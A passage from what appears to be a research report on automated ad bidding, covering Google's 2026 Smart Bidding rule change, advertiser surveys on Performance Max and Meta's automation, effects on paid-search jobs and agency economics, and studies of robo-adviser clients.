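Suppose 20 conversions are available each day at $5 each and another 20 at $15, and the target is $10. Under the old rule, a $100 budget buys the 20 cheap ones. Under the new rule, the software can bid high enough to win both kinds, since together they average $10. The budget covers a quarter of them, so it buys five at $5 and five at $15.

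| Daily budget | Old rule: conversions | Old rule: CPA | New rule: conversions | New rule: CPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20 | $5.00 | 10 | $10 |
| $200 | about 27 | $7.50 | 20 | $10 |
| $300 | about 33 | $9.00 | 30 | $10 |
| $400 | 40 | $10.00 | 40 | $10 |

This is only one way the change could work. Google has not published its method, and Vallaeys also suggests that the timing of spending or the split between channels could change.

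Google's *Frequently asked questions about changes to Target-based bid strategies* says the old behaviour was confusing and made results unpredictable when budgets changed. In the table, the new rule keeps the CPA at $10 whatever the budget. The main objection is that advertisers never get more conversions under the new rule than under the old one, and with a $100 budget they get half as many.

Practitioners argued about this before the change. Search Engine Journal's *Google Clarifies Smart Bidding Update After Advertiser Concerns* (2026) reports that Kirk Williams asked whether Google was building the system to "choose to be dumber". Mike Ryan of smec replied that the software had bid too cautiously and skipped auctions that would still have met the target. Aaron Levy described a campaign with a $12 target CPA that was paying $8, where doubling the budget might push the CPA to $16. That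 would be a fault, because $16 exceeds the target, but Google could have prevented it without also raising the $8 to $12.

An advertiser can recover most of what she had before. In the example, she can get the 20 cheap conversions back by setting a target of $5 or by switching to the strategy that maximises conversions without a target. But a $5 target is less flexible than the old arrangement. If the cheap conversions rise to $6, the campaign stops buying them, whereas under a loose target it would have bought about 17 of them for the same $100. Without a target, the campaign keeps buying, but only the budget limits the price. Google offered a tool that suggests new targets, but not for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions, which left out the smallest advertisers.

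The new rule also works in only one direction. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs* that Google's liaison Ginny Marvin confirmed the rule would not help a campaign that pays $125 when its target is $100.

Early results differ. In smec's data, the median budget-limited campaign went from about 20 per cent above its target for return on ad spend (ROAS) to roughly matching it over three weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds*). An advertiser who keeps the same target and budget loses about a sixth of her conversion value. At one British homeware retailer, the price of a click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week, so the same budget bought 37 per cent fewer clicks.

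smec also compared these campaigns with others that had enough budget. Click prices rose for the first group, and the cheap clicks it gave up became available to the second, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update*. This makes the second group an imperfect comparison, because it benefited from the change. It may also explain how Google could earn more. The budget-limited advertisers still spend their whole budgets, as Google promised, while their rivals may spend extra on the clicks they left behind.

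In *Two Weeks Into Google's tCPA and tROAS Change* (2026), the agency Amsive reports that actual CPA went from 4 per cent below target before the change to 62 per cent above it in the second week. Amsive also reports that CPA itself ended up close to where it began. If both findings cover the same campaigns, the average target must have fallen by about 40 per cent, and the gap grew mostly because advertisers lowered their targets. Amsive acknowledges that its teams were adjusting targets at the time.

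Its comparison with campaigns that have no target is more useful. Google had not changed those campaigns, but their conversion rate fell by about 30 per cent, which raised their CPA by 42 per cent. So some of the trouble that advertisers blamed on the new rule probably had another cause, such as the season or conversions that Google had not yet recorded.

### Finer goals or indirect manual control

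Vallaeys advises advertisers to let the machine set the bids and to "keep a human in charge of the objective". On this view, the values, lists and rules describe the goal in more detail. Yet his company, Optmyzr, presents value rules as a way to restore bid adjustments, the percentages by which specialists used to raise or lower their bids for a country or a device. Targets can also work much like bid adjustments. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Ads PM says target or budget changes cause no learning period* that Google's Tal Akabas said bids in a steady campaign scale in proportion to a new target. An advertiser who cuts her CPA target by 10 per cent in effect cuts all her bids by 10 per cent.

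The same setting can serve either purpose, depending on where the advertiser's number comes from. The $150 for a phone call comes from the firm's sales records, which Google cannot know unless the firm reports it. An advertiser who raises the value of mobile users because she thinks they convert more often is making a forecast that Google can usually make better. A loose target with a tight budget was closer to manual control, since the £10 in Podmore's example was not what the advertiser wanted to pay.

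In *Google Ads Is Testing PMax Channel Controls. Should Advertisers Use Them?*, Georgia Bloomberg of the agency Brainlabs uses the channel slider that Google tested in August to show how indirect control can backfire. An advertiser might see a high cost per acquisition on Display and mark it down, without knowing that Display was introducing people who later bought through Search. Bloomberg wants Google to provide experiments alongside such controls.

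An advertiser who has run her own experiment may have good reason to overrule the software. Suppose a holdout test shows that the ads caused only half the sales credited to one audience. If she halves that audience's value, she lowers bids by hand, but she also directs the software for the first time toward additional sales. Google includes the rule in the conversion value it reports, so a ROAS of 6 for that audience would drop to 3 even before any bid changed. To see whether the adjustment worked, she would have to look at the shop's total sales.

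## What advertisers and investors say in surveys and interviews

Even advertisers who set their values and targets carefully depend mostly on the platform's own reports to find out whether those settings worked. Many ad buyers say these reports do not tell them enough. Surveys show roughly how many share this view and interviews show what they mean by it, but neither can establish that a complaint is correct.

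### Who answered the surveys

The largest recent survey is State of PPC (pay-per-click, the trade's name for search ads and similar advertising). According to Swydo's *The Agency Survival Guide for 2026* (2026), 1,306 people from agencies, in-house teams and freelance practices answered the latest edition. TrueClicks, which makes software for auditing ad accounts, runs the survey with partners that include Optmyzr and smec. These firms earn money by helping people supervise automated campaigns, so they benefit if supervision seems hard.

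Three of the survey's organisers discuss its results in *State of PPC 2026* (2026), a podcast from Smarter Ecommerce (smec). The survey ends with a vote for the most influential experts in the field, open only to people who finish it. The vote probably attracts specialists who follow those experts rather than shop owners who set up one campaign and left it alone.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Survey Says PPC Is Getting Harder* reports that 53 per cent of respondents found campaigns harder to manage than two years earlier, 31 per cent about the same and 16 per cent easier. The last column of this table converts the figures for the reasons they gave into shares of all respondents.

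| Reason given | Share of that group | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Harder: less insight from ad platforms | 62% | 33% |
| Harder: less accuracy | 62% | 33% |
| Harder: more competition | 45% | 24% |
| Harder: less control | 43% | 23% |
| Easier: better automated bidding | 45% | 7% |
| Easier: AI tools and language models | 39% | 6% |
| Easier: better automated targeting | 38% | 6% |

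More people complained of lost insight than of lost control. Only 7 per cent of all respondents found the job easier because automated bidding had improved, although some who found it harder overall may also have liked the bidding. Wijnand Meijer, co-founder of TrueClicks, said on the podcast that he was not sure what people meant by "harder". Some may have meant running a campaign, and others reaching a client's goals while competition raises prices.

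In the 2024 edition, 49 per cent said the job had become harder. MediaPost's *Pay-Per-Click Campaigns Are Harder To Manage, Experts Say* attributed this to data lost in automated campaigns such as Performance Max, but if that edition resembled the latest one, many of the 49 per cent had other reasons. The rise to 53 per cent is not firm evidence of a trend. Even in random samples of about 1,100 and 1,306 people, a 4-point difference would be only borderline significant, and these samples were not random.

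*Artificial Intelligence in Search Marketing 2026* (2026), from Northwestern University's Spiegel Research Center, is much more positive. Of 198 American marketers, most of them managers or executives, 76 per cent rated AI as very or extremely effective at improving their search marketing. But "AI" here included ChatGPT and writing tools, so the result is weak evidence about campaigns that run themselves. The most relevant question was to what extent respondents "allow AI to automate bidding decisions", to which 23 per cent answered fully and 11 per cent not at all. The centre interprets this as reluctance to give up control of money.

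Another answer in the same survey makes that interpretation doubtful. Asked which areas of paid search were AI-assisted, only 27 per cent of respondents chose bidding, although nearly 90 per cent had said that they let AI automate bids at least a little. Many people who let software set their bids apparently do not think of it as AI. Digiday's *Marketers embrace AI for social and retail media* (2026), a survey of just over 100 marketers, may have the same problem. Among those who used AI in social or retail media campaigns, 32 per cent said they used it to buy ad space, and Digiday concluded that most do not trust AI agents with budgets. But respondents who were thinking of chatbots and agents could have answered no even if Meta's software was buying all their ads.

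Results for small groups within these surveys can also be misleading. Spiegel Research Center describes marketers with 16 or more years of experience as the most sceptical because they were the only group in which anyone reported that AI had hurt their returns. But that group had about 12 people (6 per cent of the sample), and one of them (8 per cent) reported harm.

Worry about automation does not seem to stop media buyers from spending. McKinsey's *The agentic advertising economy* (2026) reports a survey of 182 American media buyers, of whom 42 per cent named reliance on "black box optimization" as a key risk of AI. Nearly three-quarters expected their total ad spending to rise over the next year. If everyone answered both questions, at least one in six gave both answers. McKinsey did not report how much of the extra money would go to automated campaigns.

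Advertisers' associations have focused more on agencies than on ad platforms. In June 2026 the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) in the United States published a survey on media transparency. Its main result, according to ANA's *Media Practice Reports*, was that 56 per cent of marketers had updated their contracts with media agencies within the past year. Advertisers can require better reports in their agency contracts, but they normally have to accept Google's and Meta's standard terms.

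### Not seeing where the money went

The oldest complaint about Performance Max is that advertisers could not see what they had bought. AdExchanger gives the example of a museum with good activities for children. The software might advertise it to people searching for child care, write new ads for them, and run the campaign without the museum knowing. The museum could not judge whether this was a good idea or copy it elsewhere if it was.

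Seer Interactive's *Performance Max Predictions* records the agency staff's guesses about what Google's new channel reports would show. Brittany Sager said she would not be surprised if Gmail or Discover outperformed YouTube for some kinds of business. Her colleague Rene Radloff suspected that Gmail brought many clicks but few sales.

Buyers disagree about how far the reports have solved the problem. Kyle Rovinski of the agency Duncan Channon told Digiday in July 2026 that the reports, negative keywords and the option to exclude a company's own customer lists had helped restore buyers' confidence. But Digiday's *Google is slowly opening its black box* found marketers unconvinced when the channel report came out, and at a Digiday event in May 2026 a buyer still complained of "barely any information" on where ads ran and how each placement performed. Both views can be true, because a total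 for the whole Display Network does not show which websites were worth paying for.

In Search Engine Land's *How Google, Meta, and Microsoft Ads are earning* (2025), experienced advertisers complained that Meta's flexible ad format does not show results for individual images and texts. A shop can learn that a set of ten pictures sold shoes, but not which picture to use in its catalogue. The article's author, Navah Hopkins, thought Google was slowly showing advertisers more while Meta was showing them less. Her contributors chose to take part, and she does not say how many there were.

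### Not being able to refuse

Digiday's July 2026 article *Google quietly gives ground on PMax controls* covers a pilot that let some advertisers drop search partners and the Display Network. Being forced to buy those ads was a main grievance for the buyers in the article. David Dweck, president of Go Fish Digital, called both networks "remnant inventory", meaning leftover ad space that is hard to sell. Rovinski said search advertisers do not like the Display Network and do not want to opt in. He said of the product's earlier form, "You could not trust it." Sam Clarke of Crossmedia said the lack of strategic controls was one of the biggest frustrations at launch. Brian Pappas of Moroch was encouraged that Google was at least letting buyers test an opt-out.

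Digiday spoke to buyers who already had the feature, some of whom had presumably asked for it, so its article is better evidence of why buyers wanted it than of how many did. The State of PPC survey gives some idea of how many. Mike Ryan of smec said on the podcast that 48 per cent of respondents complained about a lack of granular control in Performance Max. He also described two workarounds, with 37 per cent running it alongside an ordinary Shopping campaign and 17 per cent supplying only a product catalogue to favour Shopping ads. But the 37 per cent may not all have been trying to get around the lack of control, since Frederick Vallaeys replied that Google has always meant Performance Max to run on top of other campaigns.

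Advertisers complain about Meta settings that they thought they had refused. In Digiday's *‘Google doesn’t care that it’s terrible’*, a record of the May event, one buyer said her team had often used Advantage+ Audience, but not in every campaign. Two weeks into a campaign meant to run without it, they found it switched on, and the ads had reached 15 million people. She blamed Meta for hiding the settings. Someone on the team may have missed a default, but if a professional team can miss one for two weeks, many smaller advertisers will too.

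Another buyer at the event noticed that an ad looked wrong and found that the platform had turned on an effect called "reveal over time" without sending an email about it. Hopkins's contributors wanted Meta to stop turning on creative enhancements for whole accounts. Bookshop.org and Exverus had similar experiences.

Changes to an ad's appearance can also cause compliance problems. A buyer who works on pharmaceutical ads said that Microsoft had introduced a video placement that advertisers could not decline. It changed how the ad looked, someone responsible for regulatory compliance objected, and the team paused the campaign for about two weeks. Microsoft later added an opt-out. A conversion target cannot express a legal requirement about an ad's appearance, so the advertiser needed a way to reject the placement, and better bidding would not have helped.

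### Not knowing why results changed

Specialists have fewer ways to find out why an automated campaign had a bad week. TJ Kropp, head of search at Ramp97, told Digiday that Google's typical response to buyers is to "give it time" and trust its AI. Digiday's *Advertisers are starting to walk away from platforms’ AI solutions* presents his comment as part of a drift away from automated products in 2025, though it notes that revenue from those products was still growing quickly. Steve Gerencser of Web Narwhal asked for transparency rather than changes to the automation: "let us see what it's doing".

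Google now also offers software agents that explain campaigns and recommend changes. John Geletka, who runs a creative agency, says in Digiday's *‘Trust becomes the product’* that marketers increasingly have to trust recommendations without fully understanding the mechanics behind them. An advertiser who gets an explanation from the company that sold her the ads still has to trust that company, unless she can test the explanation.

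Frequent product changes make diagnosis harder. Andrew Sutton, another of Hopkins's contributors, said that Meta changes or removes features as soon as advertisers start to understand them. Even with every report available, a specialist might have struggled to explain why Amsive's campaigns without a target also got worse after August 2026, since Google's new rule did not affect them.

### Not being able to check the platform's figures

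Some buyers find ways to check. One at the May event compared Google's location report with Google Analytics, which records visits to the advertiser's own site. The buyer reported that well over half of the traffic came from outside the chosen places, unless she had also excluded the other places. Google Analytics infers location in its own way, which may explain part of the gap, but a gap that large deserves investigation.

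A simpler check is to phone the leads. Another buyer said that Performance Max had produced lead numbers "through the roof" without a single credible lead. The problem resembles that of the law firm that counts web forms, and better conversion data might have fixed it. Online shops have less trouble with this because a completed purchase is harder to fake than a form. That may be why one person at the event called Performance Max "garbage" for leads but one of the biggest revenue drivers in e-commerce.

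In a Lunio survey of 131 marketers, cited by PPC Land, about three-quarters said they lose ad budget to bots, and half said bidding software now optimises towards automated traffic. Lunio sells bot protection, and its respondents reported what they believed rather than what they had measured.

*State of Data 2026* (2026), published by the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an industry body whose members include the big platforms, calls the industry's measurement systems "fundamentally broken". It blames privacy rules and platform changes for scattering the data. Buyers who distrust the platforms would add that the platforms decide which data buyers get back. For example, Sophie Logan warned in Search Engine Land that the optimisation score Google shows each account can persuade clients their account is bad when it merely departs from Google's automated preferences.

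### Satisfied users and small firms

Even so, Ryan reported that 65 per cent of Performance Max users in the State of PPC survey were satisfied with the product's results, about the same share as for ordinary Shopping campaigns. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13 per cent were satisfied and also complained about control, and both judgments may well have been justified.

The figure leaves out people who gave up. If 100 shops try a product, 40 leave unhappy and 39 of the remaining 60 like it, a survey of current users will report 65 per cent satisfaction, although only 39 of the 100 were satisfied. Surveys of ordinary Shopping campaigns leave out the same group, so comparing the two figures is more useful than looking at either alone. Most users also judge results from the dashboard. In Haus's tests of Advantage+, the dashboard favoured the automated campaigns while the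 experiments favoured manual ones, so a user can be satisfied with sales that the ads did not cause.

These surveys include few of the people with most to gain from automation. Only 13 per cent of Spiegel Research Center's sample, about 26 people, worked at organisations with fewer than 50 employees. Vallaeys said that the State of PPC respondents are experts who run ads for a living, and that automation suits many businesses that have never advertised. Ryan agreed that it lifts small firms while it "cuts down the tall poppies". Both men sell services to those experts, so they had little to gain by conceding this. A plumber who never had a specialist may have to choose between an automated campaign and none, and would not have known how to use the controls she gives up.

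Agency buyers have the opposite interest, since clients pay them partly for work that the software now does. The May event was for buyers of programmatic advertising, who purchase space through software that competes with Performance Max for budgets. Digiday granted them anonymity, so they could speak freely but nobody can check what they said. One claimed that no client sees success with Performance Max and that clients ask for it because it is "a sexy thing", but a colleague in the same discussion praised its sales. If clients ask for it because it is fashionable, competition can spread automation even where nobody has shown that it sells more.

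### Investors

All of these surveys were of marketers, whose complaints apply only partly to people who use robo-advisers. A robo-adviser's client can normally see which funds she owns and look up their prices elsewhere, so she does not depend on the firm to tell her what her money is worth. The main thing she cannot see is the calculation behind her portfolio.

Investors who can see their holdings may still not understand the risk. Unilever's pension trustees knew what their fund held but not how risky it was. A robo-adviser's client who sees that she has 80 per cent in shares may not realise that she will lose 32 per cent of her money if shares fall by 40 per cent and bonds stay flat. She might truthfully call the service transparent without knowing this, so a researcher who wants to find out whether she understands her portfolio would have to ask her how much she could lose.

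The timing of the question also matters, because clients who have only seen markets rise have had little reason to want to talk to a person. Some who wanted to during a fall may have closed their accounts. A survey of current clients would miss them, as well as people who considered the service but chose a human adviser instead.

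## Effects on paid-search specialists and agencies

Many of the ad buyers who complain about automated campaigns used to do the software's work by hand. The table compares a paid-search specialist's tasks when she set every bid herself with the same tasks in 2026.

| Task | Under manual bidding | With automated campaigns in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Lists and groups them, and adds more after reading which searches led to sales | Suggests search themes and blocks unwanted terms |
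| Bids | Sets one for each keyword and keeps adjusting it | Sets a budget and a CPA or ROAS target |
| Placements | Picks websites and videos | Blocks some sites and ranks or caps a few channels |
| Ad copy | Writes each finished ad | Supplies headlines and images, limits what the software may write and checks the results |
| Testing | Compares two ads or two bids | Compares whole campaigns, ideally with a holdout |
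| Measurement | Installs tracking code and reads the cost per sale for each keyword | Connects sales records and checks the platform's count against the shop's takings |
| Data feeds | Keeps prices and stock correct | Also groups products by margin or past sales |
| Values | Works out what a sale is worth in order to choose a bid | Tells the software what each conversion is worth |

Few specialists rely entirely on automation. On Smarter Ecommerce's podcast, the organisers of the State of PPC survey said that exact-match keywords were still far more popular than looser matching. But bidding has changed a great deal. If a sale was worth $20 and a keyword turned 4 per cent of clicks into sales, a specialist could pay up to 80 cents a click, but she had to estimate the 4 per cent from her own results. Now she reports the $20, and the software estimates each person's chance of buying.

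### Deskilling and the loss of practice

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American writer Harry Braverman argued that managers divide up skilled work, keeping the planning for themselves and giving the simple tasks to lower-paid workers, who lose their knowledge of the whole job and their bargaining power. Sociologists call this deskilling. In paid search, knowledge such as a keyword's 4 per cent conversion rate has moved to Google rather than to the specialist's employer. Braverman's theory predicts that employers will need fewer specialists and pay less for experience.

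In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators who only monitor an automated industrial plant lose the practice they need to take over when the automation fails. The first operators had at least learned by running the plant by hand, but their successors would not have.

If the shop's tracking code breaks and records every purchase twice, the software will calculate that 8 per cent of clicks lead to sales and bid up to $1.60. A specialist who has bid on that keyword for years will doubt the 8 per cent, while a newcomer may think she has had a record week. If Bainbridge is right, employers will probably value experienced supervisors now but run short of them later if they stop training beginners.

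### Paid-search teams

The State of PPC survey found that teams managing more than $1 million of advertising a month have 20 per cent fewer people than two years ago. Swydo treats this as a gain in efficiency, but higher click prices could explain part of it. If clicks become 10 per cent more expensive, a small team that spent $950,000 a month would pass $1 million by buying the same number of clicks, which would lower the average size of teams above that threshold.

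Generative AI may also have contributed. Respondents said AI saves them an average of 5.2 hours a week, or 13 per cent of a 40-hour week. If employers cut jobs to match all of that time, the cuts would account for about two-thirds of the 20 per cent. Wijnand Meijer, one of the organisers, doubted that firms could yet cut even a tenth of a team, and Frederick Vallaeys noted that people save more time with scripts, small programs that follow fixed rules, than with AI. The survey therefore does not show how much of the 20 per cent is due to Performance Max.

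### Jobs at agencies

Briefly's *UK ad agencies undergo their biggest exodus of staff* gives 2025 figures from the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising, a trade body that counts staff at British agencies.

| British agency staff | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 26,787 | 24,963 | −7% |
| Creative agencies | 14,775 | 12,659 | −14% |
| Other agencies (by subtraction) | 12,012 | 12,304 | +2% |
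| Staff aged 25 or under | 3,632 | 2,936 | −19% |

The other agencies, presumably mostly media agencies that buy the ads, grew slightly. They should have shrunk if automated buying were the main cause of the losses. The losses were among people who make ads, which suggests that generative AI or weak demand for creative work mattered more than automated bidding. But Performance Max and Advantage+ now make ads too, so the effects of generative AI and automated buying are hard to separate fully. Almost 60 per cent of those who left had resigned.

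People aged 25 or under were 14 per cent of staff but accounted for 38 per cent of the net loss. Their numbers fall whenever agencies recruit less, because people leave the group when they turn 26. Hiring was also down across the UK economy. It was 14 per cent lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026), a government snapshot, and entry-level hiring had fallen by about as much. Hiring of graphic designers had fallen by 28 per cent, but the snapshot calls for more research before anyone draws conclusions about AI.

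Junior posts have declined similarly in other countries. In the United States, staff-level advertising jobs have fallen by 11 per cent since 2022, while managerial posts have stayed roughly steady, according to EMARKETER's *Advertising industry internships continue to fall amid AI and uncertainty*. In Australia, an IAB review of 54 digital advertising organisations in May 2026 found that only 1 per cent of vacancies were entry-level and half required at least six years' experience. *Agencies react to 1% entry-level hiring* (McCleery, 2026) reports that the regional chief talent officer at the agency group Publicis disputed this picture and pointed to the company's own junior hiring.

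This pattern fits Bainbridge's account better than the simplest version of deskilling, in which lower-paid beginners replace experts. But none of these counts separates paid-search specialists from copywriters or television buyers. Researchers could learn more by comparing paid-search teams at firms that adopted Performance Max early with teams at similar firms that adopted it late.

### Mergers and cuts at the large groups

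The largest single cut followed Omnicom's purchase of its rival Interpublic (IPG) in November 2025. MediaPost's *Omnicom CFO* (2026) reports that Omnicom expected to lose 15,000 people during 2026, an eighth of its staff, leaving about 105,000. Sostav's *Omnicom завершила сокращение штата* (2026) reports that it had completed the cuts by late October. According to Economía Digital's *Omnicom prevé cerrar este año con 15.000 empleados menos* (2026), Omnicom's finance chief, Phil Angelastro, said the cuts had not affected any staff who deal directly with clients. If so, few paid-search specialists lost their jobs in this round. However, Omnicom had just lost PepsiCo's business, so Angelastro had reason to reassure its other clients.

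AdNews' *‘Hundreds’ more jobs to go at WPP* (2026) reports that the British group WPP had 99,000 staff at the end of 2025, down from 108,000 a year earlier, after it lost clients and its revenue fell. Some of those clients may have left because of automation, but others moved their work to competing agencies.

*Same AI, Different Outcomes at the Agency Holding Companies* (Brinsa, 2026) compares five large groups that use AI in the same parts of their business. Omnicom grew fastest, by 5.8 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 by its own measure, and also cut the most staff. Two others were shrinking and cutting jobs, and one was growing slowly with a stable staff. Markus Brinsa, a consultant who compiled the figures with an AI model, warns that the groups measure growth differently and that headcounts mix layoffs with businesses sold. The differences suggest that AI was not the main influence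 on staffing, since groups with the same tools should otherwise have changed in more similar ways.

### Pay

Duane Brown's annual salary survey had 445 responses from more than 50 countries in 2026. Search Engine Land's *PPC salaries are splitting* gives the American medians, not adjusted for inflation.

| Experience | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 years | $80,000 | $75,000 | $87,500 |
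| 6–9 years | $100,000 | $110,000 | $100,000 |
| 10–15 years | $125,000 | $133,500 | $135,000 |
| Over 15 years | $150,000 | $140,000 | $150,000 |

Benjamin Wenner argues that automation is squeezing mid-career specialists, who run campaigns well but do little else. Deskilling would have that effect. In 2026, people with 6 to 9 years' experience earned 14 per cent more than those with 3 to 5 years, down from 25 per cent in 2022. But in 2025 the gap was 47 per cent. Pay in an occupation rarely changes that fast, so much of the movement probably comes from differences in who answered the survey each year.

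The evidence on pay in Europe is no clearer. Median pay for people with 10 to 15 years' experience fell from £60,000 to £50,000 in a year in Britain, but rose from €50,000 in 2024 to €65,625 in 2026 in the European Union. These surveys also omit specialists who have left the occupation, so median pay could rise while the number of jobs fell if automation pushed out the lowest-paid people.

### Fees and AI costs

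About one in five agencies in the State of PPC survey still bill ongoing work by the hour, including around a quarter of those in Europe. If an agency bills a client for 100 hours a month at $100 an hour and pays its staff $6,000 for that time, it makes a profit of $4,000. If software cuts the work to 80 hours but staff pay stays the same, the fee falls to $8,000 and the profit to $2,000. Meijer calls this giving yourself a pay cut for getting better at the job. Hourly billing also gives agencies a reason to automate slowly, unless they expect clients to leave for a cheaper rival.

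Under a flat fee, the agency would keep the $2,000 until the client asked for a lower price. *Out Of The Frying Pan, Into The Opaque Margin Fire*, a 2026 MediaPost commentary, describes contracts that pay for results as the replacement for timesheets. A weakness of these contracts is that an agency paid for each attributed conversion gains by buying ads on searches for the client's own name.

Agencies also have to pay for AI. *Faster Work, Smaller Invoice* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises a Digiday survey of 30 agency professionals. In the survey, 70 per cent said AI had saved money by speeding up tasks, and 17 per cent (about five respondents) said it had saved money by replacing roles. Nearly a third said AI had cost more than they expected, and 31 per cent charged clients extra for adding it to existing services.

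Some agencies in effect absorb the cost of AI. Go Fish Digital feeds meeting notes and call recordings into an AI system so that clients barely notice when an employee leaves. Brinsa observes that this kind of benefit never appears on an invoice. Go Fish Digital tracks each employee's AI spending to the cent. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agents now buy media, so agencies are metering them* that other agencies now cap the daily usage of AI agents that buy advertising and log what the agents do.

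### Reselling advertising space

Many agencies also earn money through what the trade calls principal media, which clients find hard to check. The agency buys ad space itself, often in bulk, and resells it at a price that includes an undisclosed margin. If it buys a thousand ad views for $10 and sells them for $14, the client sees only the $14. *Principal media* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a 2016 investigation for the ANA found markups of 30 to 90 per cent.

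In ANA's *Governance Around Principal Media Failing to Keep Pace With Industry Adoption* (2026), 58 per cent of 114 marketers said their companies had used ad space resold by their agencies in the past year, up from 47 per cent in a 2024 study. The samples are small, so the rise could be partly chance. Automated campaigns are at most an indirect cause. Agencies cannot buy search ads in advance to resell, because Google auctions them live, and resale is most common in television. On the open web, where software also competes for the business, the share of these marketers buying resold space fell from 68 to 43 per cent. Rijo attributes the growth partly to agencies' need for profits that their fees no longer provide.

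An agency that an advertiser hires to check on Google may also sell advertising itself. If it has television slots to resell, it has a reason to advise the advertiser against Performance Max even when Performance Max works. In the ANA study, 90 per cent of marketers said their top concern was uncertainty about whether such recommendations served their interests, but only 57 per cent had rules for buying media that agencies resell.

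### The June 2025 fall in agency shares

In June 2025, after a press report that Meta would launch fully automated advertising tools by 2026, shares in the large agency groups fell by as much as 4 per cent. EMARKETER names Publicis, Omnicom, WPP and IPG among them. Meta's marketing chief, Alex Schultz, responded that the company "believes in the future of agencies".

A fall in share prices shows that investors expected lower profits, but it is little evidence about jobs. The fall may also understate their worry, because Zuckerberg had already described the plan in public and prices may already have reflected it. Either way, 4 per cent is a small drop for companies whose work Meta was offering to do. The fall also does not show whether investors feared automated buying or automated creative work, since Meta proposed both.

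Longer-term falls in share prices have even more possible causes. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ міняє правила гри на світовому ринку інтернет-реклами*, reported that Omnicom's shares had lost 20 per cent between the announcement of the IPG merger in December 2024 and June 2026. He names AI tools and weak business spending as pressures on the whole industry, and doubts about the merger may also have contributed. Omnicom's chief executive, John Wren, was optimistic about AI and predicted that the "messy middle" between advertisers and the places where ads run would collapse. That middle includes much of what media agencies do.

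### The argument that the work has moved

Many people in the industry argue that automation has not made specialists' work less skilled. They say the skill now lies in data, measurement and creative material, and that employers cannot find enough people who have it. The State of PPC survey supports their view of where the skill now lies. Swydo reports that agencies' three main difficulties with clients were getting them to improve their websites and offers, measuring conversions, and getting timely answers, all of which lie outside the ad account. Clients were least satisfied with agencies' help in measuring return on investment, with 19 per cent unhappy.

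The change also helps to explain why in-house teams want to keep the work. Swydo points out that customer data sits in the advertiser's systems rather than the agency's. The share of in-house teams committed to running paid search entirely themselves rose from 44 to 73 per cent in two years. These figures cover only companies that already have in-house teams, so they do not show how many advertisers have left agencies.

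The evidence that know-how is scarce is weaker. Digiday's *Marketers’ AI use rises, but tech skills stall*, a survey of 142 brand and agency professionals, found that expertise had not kept up with the use of AI. Gartner (2026) found in a survey of 401 marketing leaders that labour was taking a larger share of marketing budgets. But employers who lack a skill usually pay more for it or teach it. *Performance marketing salaries*, from the British recruiter Digital Waffle, describes strong demand for people who can prove that ads brought in extra revenue. Yet it puts pay growth in the field at 3.0 per cent, against 3.8 per cent across the disciplines it covers. In *CMOs Face Headwinds Even as Marketing Value and AI Impact Grow*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, companies most often blamed a lack of people, time and money rather than a missing skill, and training took only 3.8 per cent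 of marketing spending.

Even if the work has become more skilled, Bainbridge's problem remains, because today's experts mostly learned the work by running campaigns themselves. MediaPost's *How Cutting Entry-Level Agency Jobs Impacts The Entire Industry* (2026) describes a report from the 4As, the American agencies' association, which suggests that agencies have ended the apprenticeships that trained their future leaders. Software is also taking over beginners' tasks. MediaPost's *Media Agents Now Equivalent To An Assistant Media Planner* (2026) describes research by the software vendor Basis Technologies in which team leaders rated AI agents about equal to an assistant planner.

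Some agencies are still hiring beginners. Ad Age's *How Agencies Are Reshaping Junior-Level Roles and Training in the AI Era* reports that the agency Salt XC hired 100 people in two months, mostly for entry-level jobs, and that other agencies are adding apprenticeships and shadowing. If these efforts stay small, any shortage of experienced supervisors may not appear until the early 2030s, when the people agencies did not hire in 2025 would have had at least six years' experience.

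## Studies of robo-adviser clients' accounts

Robo-advisers often take over work that clients were doing themselves, whereas automated campaigns took over work that advertisers had paid specialists to do. Researchers have obtained account records from several firms, showing what clients held before and after they joined. The services differ in how much they leave clients to do. A brokerage in India and a workplace savings scheme in France propose changes and wait for the client's approval, while Vanguard and Wealthfront in the United States trade for clients once they have accepted a plan.

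### Services that propose and wait

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018 working paper, published in a finance journal in 2019) examines a tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. The tool loads the shares a client already owns and adds up to 15 heavily traded ones. It then searches for the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above that of a safe asset, divided by volatility. The client sees her current portfolio beside the proposed one and can place all the trades with a single click, which the median user did only once.

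The tool's effect depended on how many shares the client held beforehand. Clients with one or two shares roughly doubled that number, their portfolios became much less volatile, and their returns improved relative to the market. Clients with more than ten held slightly fewer afterwards. Their volatility fell a little and their returns did not change significantly, but they traded more and paid the brokerage more in fees. Across all users, monthly fees rose by 155 rupees, about 15 per cent.

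Using the tool also weakened some bad habits. Many investors are more likely to sell shares that have gained value than shares that have lost it, which economists call the disposition effect. Before using the tool, clients were about 2 percentage points more likely to sell a winner than a loser. Afterwards, the gap was about 1.4 points.

Clients chose when to use the tool, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as a decision to take investing more seriously. D'Acunto and his co-authors therefore looked at days when the brokerage had its human advisers phone clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who missed the call. Most results held, but this comparison showed no fall in volatility.

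This comparison does not fully remove the bias that arises because clients choose whether to use the tool. If advisers ring 200 clients, 100 answer, and 20 of those use the tool, the study compares those 20 with the 100 who missed the call, most of whom would have declined. Comparing everyone who answered with everyone who did not would have been safer, although it would have diluted the effect and made it harder to detect.

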